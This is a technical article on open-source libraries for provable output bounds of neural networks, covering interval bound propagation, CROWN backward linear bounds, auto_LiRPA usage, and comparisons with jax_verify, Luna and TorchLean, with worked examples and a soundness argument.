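# Open-source libraries for automatic perturbation analysis of computational graphs

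## What a provable output bound is

Automatic perturbation analysis is a family of techniques for computing limits on a program's outputs when its inputs are known only to lie in some set. The user gives a library a program, usually a neural network written in PyTorch or JAX (two Python frameworks for numerical computing) or saved in ONNX (a file format for exchanging trained networks), and specifies the input set. The library returns a lower and an upper bound on each output, mathematically guaranteed to hold for every input in the set. The main example is auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for PyTorch that Xu, Shi and colleagues presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020).

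People want such guarantees for programs that nobody can check by reading them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and issues an advisory. An engineer wants to know that whenever an intruder is close and on a collision course, the advisory is never "clear of conflict", whatever the speeds and angles. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of this type.

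### Graphs, input sets and sound bounds

The libraries work on a program represented as a computational graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are elementary operations and whose edges carry their results. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the toy function f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU(t) = max(0, t) is a nonlinear function common in neural networks. The graph of f has four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3. A Transformer's graph is much longer but has the same form. The inputs and the network's weights are also nodes, but they only hold values. Xu and colleagues treat inputs and weights the same way, so the same method can bound the output when the weights change and the input stays fixed.

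The perturbation set is the set of inputs (or weights) over which a bound must hold. It is often a box, which gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit, or a ball of radius ε around a given point. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the ball is also a box. For example, each pixel value in an image can change by up to ε. Other sets are possible. For a program that reads text, Xu and colleagues let up to a fixed number of words in a sentence be replaced by synonyms.

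A lower or upper bound on the output is sound if no input in the perturbation set violates it. If x in the toy function ranges over [0, 1], the output ranges over [3, 4]. A lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10 are sound but loose. An upper bound of 3.9 is unsound because x = 1 gives 4, even though 95% of the inputs give outputs below 3.9.

Output bounds can be used to answer yes-or-no questions about a program if the question is expressed as a condition on a numerical output. For example, an image classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Adding a final node that subtracts a rival class's score from the correct class's score makes this difference the graph's output. If the lower bound on the difference is above zero, the correct class scores higher than the rival for every input in the set.

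A lower bound below zero is inconclusive. There may be an input that flips the classification, or the bound may just be loose. A method that can return this "unknown" result is sound but incomplete. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. Complete verifiers split the problem into parts and bound each one (branch-and-bound), but the computation required can grow exponentially.

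### Why tests and exact computation both fall short

Running the program on many inputs cannot replace a bound, because the largest output over even a million tests is only a lower limit on the true maximum. The same is true of a targeted search. The usual one is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most worsens the output and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 steps of this search, restarted ten times from random points, found no perturbation of a handwritten "eight" that fooled a small network. Exhaustive search over the same set found one that the network classified as a "two".

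The obstacle to computing a ReLU network's exact output range is the number of cases to consider. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its maximum quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and each of the collision avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

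A clever algorithm can skip many of these patterns, but probably not in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm. They encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each, as a network. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, since 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses and can output n only if the formula has a solution, so a fast way to compute exact output ranges would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

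*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) corrected flaws in the original proof. Because network inputs are real numbers, the construction needs a component that rejects anything not close to 0 or 1, but the component in the 2017 paper accepted every number between them. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one whose output is zero only at exactly 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks whose only activation function is ReLU.

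*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen et al., 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer and remains open for two and three.

Approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). So unless P = NP, every fast sound method must be very loose on some networks. These results concern the worst case, however. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice, and a loose bound is still enough to verify a property if it has the right sign.

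### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a lower and an upper number for every value forward through the graph. Take a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie in a box, and describe the box by its centre c (the midpoint of each range) and its radius r (half the width of each range). The outputs then lie in a box with centre c′ and radius r′:

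c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are needed because, in the worst case, each input is at the end of its range that moves the output furthest in the same direction, given the sign of its weight, so the contributions add up and never cancel. For an increasing function such as ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole computation takes about as much computing time as running the network twice.

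On the toy function IBP is exact. The range [0, 1] becomes [0, 2], then [−1, 1], then [0, 1] after the ReLU, then [3, 4]. It works out because x takes only one route through the graph. The trouble starts when a value takes two routes that meet again, as in an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and compute

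y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂

IBP correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ within [−2, 2], then bounds their sum within [−4, 4]. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. A sum of 4 would require y₁ and y₂ to both equal 2, which is impossible because y₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1. The intervals don't capture that both values depend on the same x₂.

The error compounds with depth. Applying the same pair of formulas to y₁ and y₂ gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so every two layers multiply the inputs by exactly 2. After ten layers, the true range is [−32, 32]. IBP doubles its radius at every layer and gives [−1024, 1024], which is sound but too loose to be of much use.

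### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid this by putting off the moment when numbers go in. In place of two numbers, each value gets two linear functions of the input, one below it and one above it everywhere in the perturbation set:

a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

In the example, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ are already linear. Their sum is 2x₁, since each input has its own coefficient and those of x₂ cancel. Applying the range of x₁ after this addition gives [−2, 2]. This last step is called concretization, and it turns a linear bound into a number by finding the bound's extreme value over the perturbation set.

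Nonlinear operations also need a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that lie below and above the operation on a given input range. In the toy function, the ReLU receives t = 2x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1]. On that range, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, the line joining its two end values. Substituting gives f(x) ≤ x + 3, so f is at most 4 on [0, 1]. At x = 0.5, the line is at 3.5 and the function is at 3. The relaxation causes this gap, and such gaps accumulate in a deep network. Linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) is the general name for composing such relaxations into linear bounds on a whole graph. Its standard form, CROWN, propagates the linear functions from the output back to the input.

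How much the linear functions help depends on the network. Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer in the ordinary way to classify the sentiment of sentences, then allowed one word in each sentence to be replaced by a synonym. Its accuracy on unchanged sentences was 82.0%. IBP could prove that the answer was correct and that no allowed replacement would change it for 0.6% of the test sentences, and linear bounds could prove this for 65.0%. On an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, IBP could again prove this for 0.6% of the sentences, and linear bounds for none.

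### One derivation per architecture

Around 2018, several groups independently developed nearly the same linear-bound algorithm, mostly for feed-forward networks in which each layer feeds only the next. More complex architectures needed a new derivation and new code. Wong and colleagues did this for residual networks, whose layers add their input back to their output.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) derives provable output bounds for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A node's predicted label also depends on its neighbours' attributes, so a perturbation can involve many nodes. Each attribute is a yes-or-no entry, such as whether a word occurs in a paper, so small numerical changes to it are meaningless. Zügner and Günnemann instead limit how many entries may flip, per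 node and in total. They then relax the entries to allow fractions between 0 and 1, and prove that the relaxed problem still has an optimal solution made only of zeros and ones.

The gates in recurrent networks such as the LSTM multiply two uncertain values, so relaxing the product requires planes over two variables, whereas earlier methods used lines over one. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) finds these planes by gradient descent. None of the eight earlier methods it lists covered recurrent structures. Attention in transformers is also built from products of uncertain values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2020) gives a closed formula for the planes and uses a separate forward pass for the attention layers to reduce computation.

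Xu and colleagues compared this situation with the "pre-automatic differentiation" era, when researchers who designed a new network had to derive and program its gradients themselves. Automatic differentiation removed that work by storing one derivative rule per elementary operation and using a general algorithm to chain the rules along whatever graph the user builds. Auto_LiRPA does the same for bounds, with one relaxation rule per type of operation, so a new architecture needs no new derivation as long as the library has rules for its operations. Xu and colleagues used it to train image architectures such as DenseNet and ResNeXt with provable guarantees. They reported that no earlier work supported these architectures because of the manual effort involved. The analogy is imperfect because a derivative rule needs only the values at one point, whereas the relaxation of a ReLU needs a range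 for its input, and that range is itself a bound that the library must compute first.

### Bounds with gradients

The bound computation uses only ordinary arithmetic, so PyTorch can differentiate the bound with respect to the network's weights or any free choice in the relaxations, such as the slope of the line below a ReLU. For a single output of a linear layer with weights w, IBP gives the upper bound w·c + |w|·r + b. The derivative of this bound with respect to wᵢ is cᵢ + rᵢ if wᵢ is positive and cᵢ − rᵢ if it is negative, which is the value of the i-th input in the worst case. A gradient descent step on the bound lowers the upper bound for the whole box, whereas an ordinary training step lowers the output at a single point. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers on IBP bounds and found that the networks adapt during training until the normally loose intervals become tight.

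## How a library turns a program into a graph it can bound

A user of auto_LiRPA writes the computation as ordinary PyTorch code. The program below follows the pattern in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* and bounds the toy function from the last section, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, for x between 0 and 1.

```python
import torch
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

class Toy(torch.nn.Module):
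    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(2 * x - 1) + 3

centre = torch.tensor([[0.5]])
model = BoundedModule(Toy(), centre)
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=0.5)
x = BoundedTensor(centre, box)
lower, upper = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="backward")
```

`BoundedModule` turns the model into a graph whose operations have rules for computing bounds. Its second argument is a dummy input that must have the same shape as the real inputs except in the batch dimension (the number of examples processed at once), according to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*. `PerturbationLpNorm` describes the perturbation set, here every point within 0.5 of the centre, and `BoundedTensor` attaches that set to the input. For this function, the computed bounds are 3 and 4, which match the exact range. Calling `model(x)` still runs the function normally and gives 3, its value at the centre.

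The `method` argument selects the algorithm. "backward" means CROWN and "IBP" means plain intervals. Other choices include a forward version of LiRPA, α-CROWN, and hybrids that bound the inner nodes with less computation and use CROWN only for the output. Users can also pass a matrix that multiplies the output before the library bounds it, which lets them bound the difference between two class scores without changing the model. To bound an internal node instead of the output, they can pass its name.

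### Tracing and its blind spots

auto_LiRPA builds its graph by tracing, which means running the model once on the dummy input and recording every operation. PyTorch's own exporter to ONNX can work the same way, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.onnx.utils* warns that this gives only limited support for control flow that depends on the data.

A library can handle a loop with a fixed number of steps. Ten steps of a simulated system become ten copies of the same operations in sequence, so the graph grows with the number of steps. Recurrent networks work the same way, as in one of auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, where an LSTM classifies images of handwritten digits by reading each image as a sequence of slices. If the number of steps depends on the input, however, the graph keeps the number that the dummy input produced.

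Branches are more dangerous because tracing records only the branch that the dummy input takes. Suppose the code uses a Python `if` to compute g(x) = x when x is positive and g(x) = −3x otherwise, and the dummy input is 1. The graph then computes x everywhere, so on [−1, 1] the library would give an upper bound of 1, although g(−1) = 3. PyTorch prints a warning during tracing, but the trace succeeds. Writing the function as ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) avoids the error because this form has the same values and no branch. A similar error occurs when the code computes numbers outside PyTorch, for example after converting a tensor to a NumPy array. These numbers enter the graph as constants, so the bounds ignore their dependence on the input.

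A model may exist as a PyTorch program, an exported file and a verifier's internal graph, and a proof about one need not hold for the others. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary bugs, such as a wrong padding rule or attention mask, can survive conversion without any visible failure. The verifier then produces a valid certificate for the wrong computation. ONNX's operator set is also versioned, so the meaning of an exported network depends partly on the versions of the tools involved.

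A quick check is to run the original model and the `BoundedModule` on random points of the perturbation set and compare the outputs. In the branch example, the outputs differ at every negative x. This check catches most mistakes of this kind, but agreement on many points doesn't prove that the two match everywhere.

### What each node supplies

After tracing, auto_LiRPA replaces each recorded operation with an object from a class that handles that type of operation. If the library has no class for an operation, construction stops with an error. These classes all derive from `Bound` and share four methods. The table shows these methods for the toy function's ReLU node, whose input t = 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1].

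| Method | What goes in | What comes out | For the toy ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward` | values of the node's inputs | value of the node | t = 0 gives 0 |
| `interval_propagate` | range of each input | range of the node | [−1, 1] gives [0, 1] |
| `bound_forward` | linear bounds on each input, as functions of x | linear bounds on the node, as functions of x | 2x − 1 gives 0 below and x above |
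| `bound_backward` | the node's coefficients in the bounds on the final output | coefficients for the node's inputs, and constants | upper bound: 1 gives coefficient ½ and constant ½ |

The last two rows use the same relaxation, which bounds the ReLU above by the line (t + 1)/2 and below by the line 0. `bound_forward` expresses the node in terms of the model's input. `bound_backward` takes an expression for the final output in terms of this node and rewrites it in terms of the node's own inputs. Both rely on the range [−1, 1] for t.

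Most operations fall into a few types, which reduces the work of writing these methods. Xu and colleagues give general formulas for three of the types. Affine operations, such as dense layers and convolutions, need no relaxation, and the backward rule multiplies the coefficients by the weights. For a nonlinear function of one variable, the formulas use four numbers per value, which are the slope and intercept of both the lower and the upper line. For a function of two variables, such as a product or a quotient, they use six, since each plane has two slopes and an intercept. Multiplying two uncertain matrices amounts to taking many scalar products and then a sum, which is affine.

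The library can treat an unperturbed weight as a constant because its perturbation set has only one member. To study changes in the weights, the user attaches a perturbation set to a weight tensor, just as for an input. If every layer has uncertain weights, the second layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, so an operation that was affine now needs a relaxation for products.

auto_LiRPA defines perturbation sets in classes separate from the nodes. It provides classes for balls in the usual norms, for sets in which a limited number of coordinates may change, and for synonym substitution. A new class needs one method to set up the initial bounds on the input and another to perform concretization. The nodes don't change, so the new set works with any network the library can already bound.

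### Adding an operation

Users can add an operation without changing the library. Take softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU, and suppose the library had no class for it. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes the procedure:

1. Write the computation as a PyTorch `Function`, with a `symbolic` method that gives the operation a name in the traced graph, say `MySoftplus`.
2. Call this function inside the model.
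3. Write a class `BoundMySoftplus`, derived from `Bound`, with the bounding methods.
4. Pass `custom_ops={"MySoftplus": BoundMySoftplus}` to `BoundedModule`.

The third step contains the mathematics. Softplus is increasing, so the base class can supply the interval rule if the user sets a flag. It is also convex, so the line joining its values at the ends of an interval lies above it on that interval, and any tangent lies below it. On [−1, 1], the upper line equals 0.813 at t = 0, and the tangent at t = 0 has the same value as softplus there, 0.693.

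One could avoid all this by writing softplus as an exponential, an addition and a logarithm, all of which auto_LiRPA supports. The bounds would be looser, though, because the library would relax the exponential and the logarithm separately. At t = 0, the upper line for eᵗ on [−1, 1] equals 1.543, and no line above the logarithm can be lower than ln(1 + 1.543) ≈ 0.933 at that point. So a dedicated class can be worth writing even when the existing operations suffice, but if one of its lines cuts through the function, every bound computed through that node can be unsound.

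### Supported operators and interface rules

Li and colleagues list operators that α,β-CROWN supports. This verifier uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds and adds a search for counterexamples and branch-and-bound.

| Category | Operators |
|---|---|
| Elementwise arithmetic and functions | add, subtract, multiply, divide, negate, power, absolute value, square, reciprocal, exponential, logarithm, square root, sine, cosine, tangent, arctangent |
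| Activations | ReLU, hardtanh, tanh, sigmoid, GELU |
| Linear algebra | linear layer, matrix multiplication |
| Convolution | 2D convolution, transposed 2D convolution |
| Reductions and extremes | sum, mean and maximum along an axis; max, min |
| Shape | reshape, flatten, transpose, squeeze, unsqueeze, expand, concatenate, slice, gather |
| Other | dropout, softmax |

The library also handles other operations, such as max pooling. The trigonometric functions and division matter mostly for physical systems. With them, one graph can contain a neural controller, the equations of motion of the robot it steers and the safety condition to check.

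The model must return exactly one tensor, so a model with several outputs has to concatenate them. Every input must also have a leading batch dimension that the code leaves unchanged, because the verifier uses this dimension to bound many perturbation sets at once. When α,β-CROWN splits a box into thousands of smaller ones, each becomes one entry in the batch, and code that sums or reshapes across the batch would mix them up.

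α,β-CROWN's own interface lets users write constraints almost as they would on paper, such as `(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0)` for the input. They can then ask for a proof of a property, for bounds, or for the input that minimises an output. The solver accepts only boxes as input domains. Constraints on the output must use strict inequalities.

To check a property of a function's derivative, for example whether an energy-like quantity falls over time, the user calls the operation `JacobianOP` inside the model. auto_LiRPA then extends the graph with nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, and bounds the extended graph in the usual way. For the toy function, the added nodes compute 2 when 2x − 1 is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the derivative lies in [0, 2]. According to the project's README, Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA*, the developers extended this feature to more nonlinear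 operations, including tanh and sigmoid, in December 2025.

### Other libraries

auto_LiRPA first appeared in February 2020. Its current developers are mostly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the library requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. MathWorks offers a package that lets MATLAB users run α,β-CROWN on PyTorch and ONNX models.

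jax_verify does a similar job for JAX. Its interface is a single call of the form `jax_verify.interval_bound_propagation(network_fn, input_bounds)`, where `network_fn` is any JAX function, and the user changes the method by changing the name of the called function. The range of methods is wide. Besides IBP and LiRPA it includes linear programming, semidefinite programming and an exact encoding for integer programming solvers.

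jax_verify gets its graph from JAX's system for transforming programs. JAX normally traces a function by calling it with placeholders that have a shape and a type but no value. A Python `if` on a placeholder raises an error, so tracing g from the branch example would fail, whereas a PyTorch trace drops one of g's cases with only a warning. The newest method in jax_verify's README dates from 2021, which suggests that development has slowed or stopped.

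Calling a Python library from a verifier written in C++ or MATLAB adds start-up time and makes the software harder to integrate. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ alternative. Luna takes a network in ONNX format and a property in VNN-LIB, a text format for verification problems. It does not trace the network itself, but any errors made while exporting the network to ONNX carry over.

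Each Luna node implements an interval rule and a backward rule. The nodes extend the C++ version of PyTorch's module class, so PyTorch computes gradients automatically. Adding an operation takes more work than in auto_LiRPA, because the developer must also write the code that reads its shapes, weights and attributes from the ONNX file. Luna supports fully connected layers, convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few shape operations. It does not support products of two uncertain values, division or softmax, so it cannot handle a Transformer's attention layers or most equations of motion. On the benchmarks it supports, LeCates and Wu report bounds comparable to or tighter than auto_LiRPA's, in less time overall.

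Models written in TorchLean need no conversion step. The user defines the network in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, with commands that resemble PyTorch's. TorchLean compiles the network into a graph in which each node has a label, such as `relu` or `conv2d`, with an exact mathematical definition. George and colleagues use this graph to run, differentiate and bound the network. Its values are real numbers in a proof, 32-bit floating-point numbers in a run, and intervals or linear functions in a bound computation. Tensor shapes are part of the types, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes before it runs.

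TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* lists rules for activations, arithmetic, batch normalisation, pooling, reductions and shape operations. Users have to import the trigonometric functions separately. Because the graph is represented in Lean, a proof assistant, Lean can also check bounds that other tools have produced. A network trained elsewhere still has to be converted, and George and colleagues explicitly mark the boundaries where such conversions happen.

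Many other verifiers contain some form of bound propagation. LeCates and Wu name CORA, ERAN, Marabou and several more. The table compares the four libraries described above.

| Library | Language | Source of the graph | Bounding methods | Gradients | Licence and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | Python, on PyTorch | trace of a PyTorch model | IBP, forward and backward LiRPA, α-CROWN, extensions for branch-and-bound | through the bounds | BSD 3-Clause; actively developed |
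| jax_verify | Python, on JAX | any JAX function | IBP, forward and backward LiRPA, linear, semidefinite and integer programming | through bounds computed in JAX, not through external solvers | Apache 2.0; newest listed method from 2021 |
| Luna | C++, with Python bindings | ONNX file | IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN | through the bounds, to tune slopes | public code; introduced in 2026 |
| TorchLean | Lean 4 | network written in Lean or imported | IBP, CROWN-style linear bounds, certificate checking | of the network, with a correctness proof for supported graphs | public code; introduced in 2026 |

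## Passing linear bounds backward through the graph

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the standard backward form of LiRPA, for feed-forward networks. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one CPU core to find a radius around an input within which the predicted label provably cannot change. Xu and colleagues later extended it to arbitrary computational graphs.

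CROWN starts by expressing the output as itself, which is trivially correct. It then repeatedly replaces a node in the expression with a linear function of that node's inputs. When only the graph's inputs remain, the expression is a linear bound on the whole program.

### The expression and its invariant

Let hᵢ(x) be the value of node i when the program's input is x, and let o be the output node. At every stage, the algorithm stores two coefficient matrices for each node, Aᵢ for the lower bound and A′ᵢ for the upper bound, and two vectors of constants, d and d′. For every x in the perturbation set, they satisfy

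Σᵢ Aᵢhᵢ(x) + d ≤ hₒ(x) ≤ Σᵢ A′ᵢhᵢ(x) + d′

where the sums run over all nodes. If the output has 10 numbers and node i has 512, then Aᵢ has 10 rows and 512 columns. The entry in row 3 and column 7 is the weight of the node's seventh number in the lower bound on the third output.

This double inequality is the algorithm's invariant, which means that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. At the start, Aₒ and A′ₒ are the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so both sides equal hₒ(x). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

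1. Pick a node i that still has coefficients and whose dependents (the nodes that use its value) are all finished. The output node comes first.
2. Replace the term Aᵢhᵢ by a linear function of node i's inputs that is never larger, and A′ᵢhᵢ by one that is never smaller.
3. Add the new coefficients to those that the inputs already have, and add the new constants to d and d′.
4. Set Aᵢ and A′ᵢ to zero.
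5. Repeat until only the graph's own inputs have coefficients.

Starting the backward pass from a matrix C instead of the identity gives bounds on C·hₒ, such as the difference between two class scores. These bounds are usually tighter than those from bounding each score separately and subtracting, because terms the scores share can cancel before any relaxation.

### The rules for single nodes

Only step 2 depends on the type of operation. Xu and colleagues call its rules oracle functions, and the general algorithm requires only that each rule satisfy the inequality in that step.

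The rule is exact for an affine operation h = Wt + b with input t. Since A(Wt + b) = (AW)t + Ab, the input receives the coefficients AW, and Ab is added to the constant. The upper bound works the same way. For a convolution, a transposed convolution computes AW directly, so the library doesn't need to write out W. Reshaping, slicing and concatenation only rearrange columns. Addition passes its coefficient matrix unchanged to both inputs, and subtraction flips the sign for the second.

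A nonlinear function of one variable, such as ReLU or tanh, needs a relaxation. Suppose that on the range of its input t the function σ satisfies

st + b ≤ σ(t) ≤ s′t + b′

The range must contain every value that t can take on the perturbation set. If the lower bound on the output contains the term a·σ(t), the sign of a determines which line to use. When a is positive, the lower line gives a valid bound. When a is negative, multiplying by a reverses the inequality, so the algorithm must use the upper line.

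In 2·ReLU(t) − 3·ReLU(v), with t and v in [−1, 1], each ReLU has the same lines as in the toy function, a lower line of 0 and an upper line of (x + 1)/2 for input x. The lower bound uses the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second, which gives −1.5v − 1.5. The upper bound uses the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second, which gives t + 1.

In matrix form, the rule applies this choice to each entry separately. A⁺ is A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ is A with its positive entries set to zero. The diagonal matrices D and D′ hold the slopes s and s′ for all elements of the node.

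| Operation and side | Coefficients passed to the input | Added to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, lower | AW | Ab |
| Affine, upper | A′W | A′b |
| One-input function, lower | A⁺D + A⁻D′ | A⁺b + A⁻b′ |
| One-input function, upper | A′⁺D′ + A′⁻D | A′⁺b′ + A′⁻b |

The split is entrywise because one neuron can increase one output and decrease another. The lower bound then uses the neuron's lower line in the row for the first output and its upper line in the row for the second. Functions of two variables follow the same sign rule, with planes instead of lines and a separate coefficient matrix for each input.

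In a plain ReLU network, going back through one layer combines two of these rules, so the lower-bound coefficients change from A to (A⁺D + A⁻D′)W. This resembles backpropagation, which also multiplies by each layer's weights in reverse order. If every ReLU stays on or stays off over the whole perturbation set, then D and D′ are the same matrix of zeros and ones, so the coefficients equal the gradient of the output and the bound is exact. Li and colleagues note that a backward bound pass for a single output takes about as long as a gradient pass. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs, since each one adds a row to every coefficient matrix.

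Fast-Lin, an earlier method for ReLU networks, required the upper and lower lines of each ReLU to have the same slope. D then equals D′, so both bounds use the same coefficient matrix and the signs affect only the constants. Zhang and colleagues allowed the slopes to differ and obtained certified radii up to 26% larger with a comparable amount of computation.

### A worked example

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 1] is simple enough to work through by hand. It equals −x for negative x and 0 for positive x, so its exact range is [0, 1]. Its computational graph has an input node x, a node r = ReLU(x) and an output node y = r − x. The input therefore reaches the output by two paths, one through the ReLU and one directly.

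Interval bound propagation gives r a range of [0, 1] and −x a range of [−1, 1]. Adding these ranges gives [−1, 2], because interval arithmetic does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

For the backward pass, use the relaxation 0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The table lists the coefficients after each step.

| Stage | Bound | Coefficient of y | Coefficient of r | Coefficient of x | Constant |
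|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After replacing y | both | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After replacing r | lower | 0 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| After replacing r | upper | 0 | 0 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

The node r has the positive coefficient 1, so the lower bound uses the lower line 0, and the upper bound uses the upper line 0.5x + 0.5. The direct path had already given x the coefficient −1, and the path through the ReLU adds 0 or 0.5 to it. The result is

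−x ≤ ReLU(x) − x ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

The left side is at least −1 on [−1, 1] and the right side is at most 1, so backward mode returns [−1, 1]. The upper bound is exact, because f(−1) = 1, and it is tighter than the interval one because the coefficients −1 and 0.5 partly cancel. The lower bound is no better than the interval one. The line x also lies below ReLU(x), and using it as the lower line would cancel the coefficients of x completely and give the exact lower bound of 0. Libraries can search for such lines automatically.

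### Order and constants where paths meet

When a node has several dependents, it receives coefficients from each of them, and their sum is its total weight in the bound. The algorithm must finish this sum before relaxing the node. For example, let t = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and compute y = 3t − 2t by subtracting the node v = 2t from the node u = 3t. The output equals t, so its range is [0, 1]. The node t receives the coefficient 3 from u and −2 from v. These sum to 1, so the upper bound is 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 1.

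Suppose the algorithm relaxed t as soon as the coefficient 3 arrived. The upper bound would contain 3(0.5x + 0.5). When −2 arrived later, the sign rule would select the lower line and add −2 · 0. The total would be 1.5x + 1.5, which reaches 3. This bound is sound but three times the true maximum, because the two contributions used different lines and could no longer cancel. Relaxing early would also repeat work. A graph that splits in two and merges ten times in a row has 1,024 paths, and following each one separately would repeat the work on the early nodes about a thousand times.

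To process nodes in the right order, the library first walks back from the output and counts, for each node, the dependents that influence the output. When it finishes a node, it lowers the count of each of that node's inputs by one, and a node joins the queue when its count reaches zero. The count must exclude dependents that don't influence the output, because the pass never reaches them and the count would never fall to zero. The library therefore counts again whenever it starts from a different node, for example to bound an internal value.

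A node with two inputs sends a coefficient matrix to each, but its relaxation contains only one constant. If an implementation sent a copy of the constant along with each matrix, the copies would add up wherever the paths met again. Consider ReLU(x) − x + 3, with the subtraction and the addition of 3 in a single affine node. Adding 3 to the bounds [−1, 1] on ReLU(x) − x gives the correct bounds, [2, 4]. Sending the 3 along both paths would add 6 and give [5, 7], which is false rather than just loose, because the true range is [3, 4].

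In auto_LiRPA, the `bound_backward` method returns a pair of coefficient matrices for each input, and one lower and one upper constant for the whole node. The library adds the constants to a running total kept outside the nodes. Luna, the C++ library by LeCates and Wu, passes the constants along with the coefficients and attaches them only to a node's first input. Both designs give the same total.

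### Why the result is sound

Xu and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, all coefficients of internal nodes are zero and the remaining expression is a valid linear bound on the output.

The first part is that each step preserves the invariant. Suppose the lower bound holds before the algorithm replaces node i. The rule for node i guarantees that

Aᵢhᵢ(x) ≥ Σⱼ Λⱼhⱼ(x) + Δ

where j runs over the inputs of node i, and Λⱼ and Δ are the new coefficients and constant. Replacing the left side by the right side can only lower the sum, which was already at most hₒ(x). Grouping the terms by node then changes Aⱼ to Aⱼ + Λⱼ and d to d + Δ, which is exactly what step 3 does. For the upper bound, all the inequalities point the other way.

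The second part is to show that the process ends with the coefficients of every internal node at zero. Because the graph has no cycles, one can number its nodes so that each comes after its inputs. Working down from the output, suppose the algorithm visits every node above number i exactly once. These include all the dependents of node i, so its count falls to zero exactly once, and the algorithm visits it once. After that visit, no dependent remains to give it new coefficients. By induction, this holds for every internal node.

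The proof requires only that the relaxations be valid. A poor choice of valid lines loosens the bounds but cannot make them wrong, so the library can adjust the lines afterwards. However, a relaxation computed for too narrow a range can break the guarantee, because its lines may cross the function outside that range. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the programs use floating-point numbers.

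### Forward mode

Forward mode starts at the input and gives every node its own pair of linear functions of x:

Pᵢx + pᵢ ≤ hᵢ(x) ≤ P′ᵢx + p′ᵢ

At the input node both matrices are the identity and the constants are zero. For an affine operation h = Wt + b, the signs of the weights determine which bounds on t to use. The lower bound on h is

(W⁺P + W⁻P′)x + W⁺p + W⁻p′ + b

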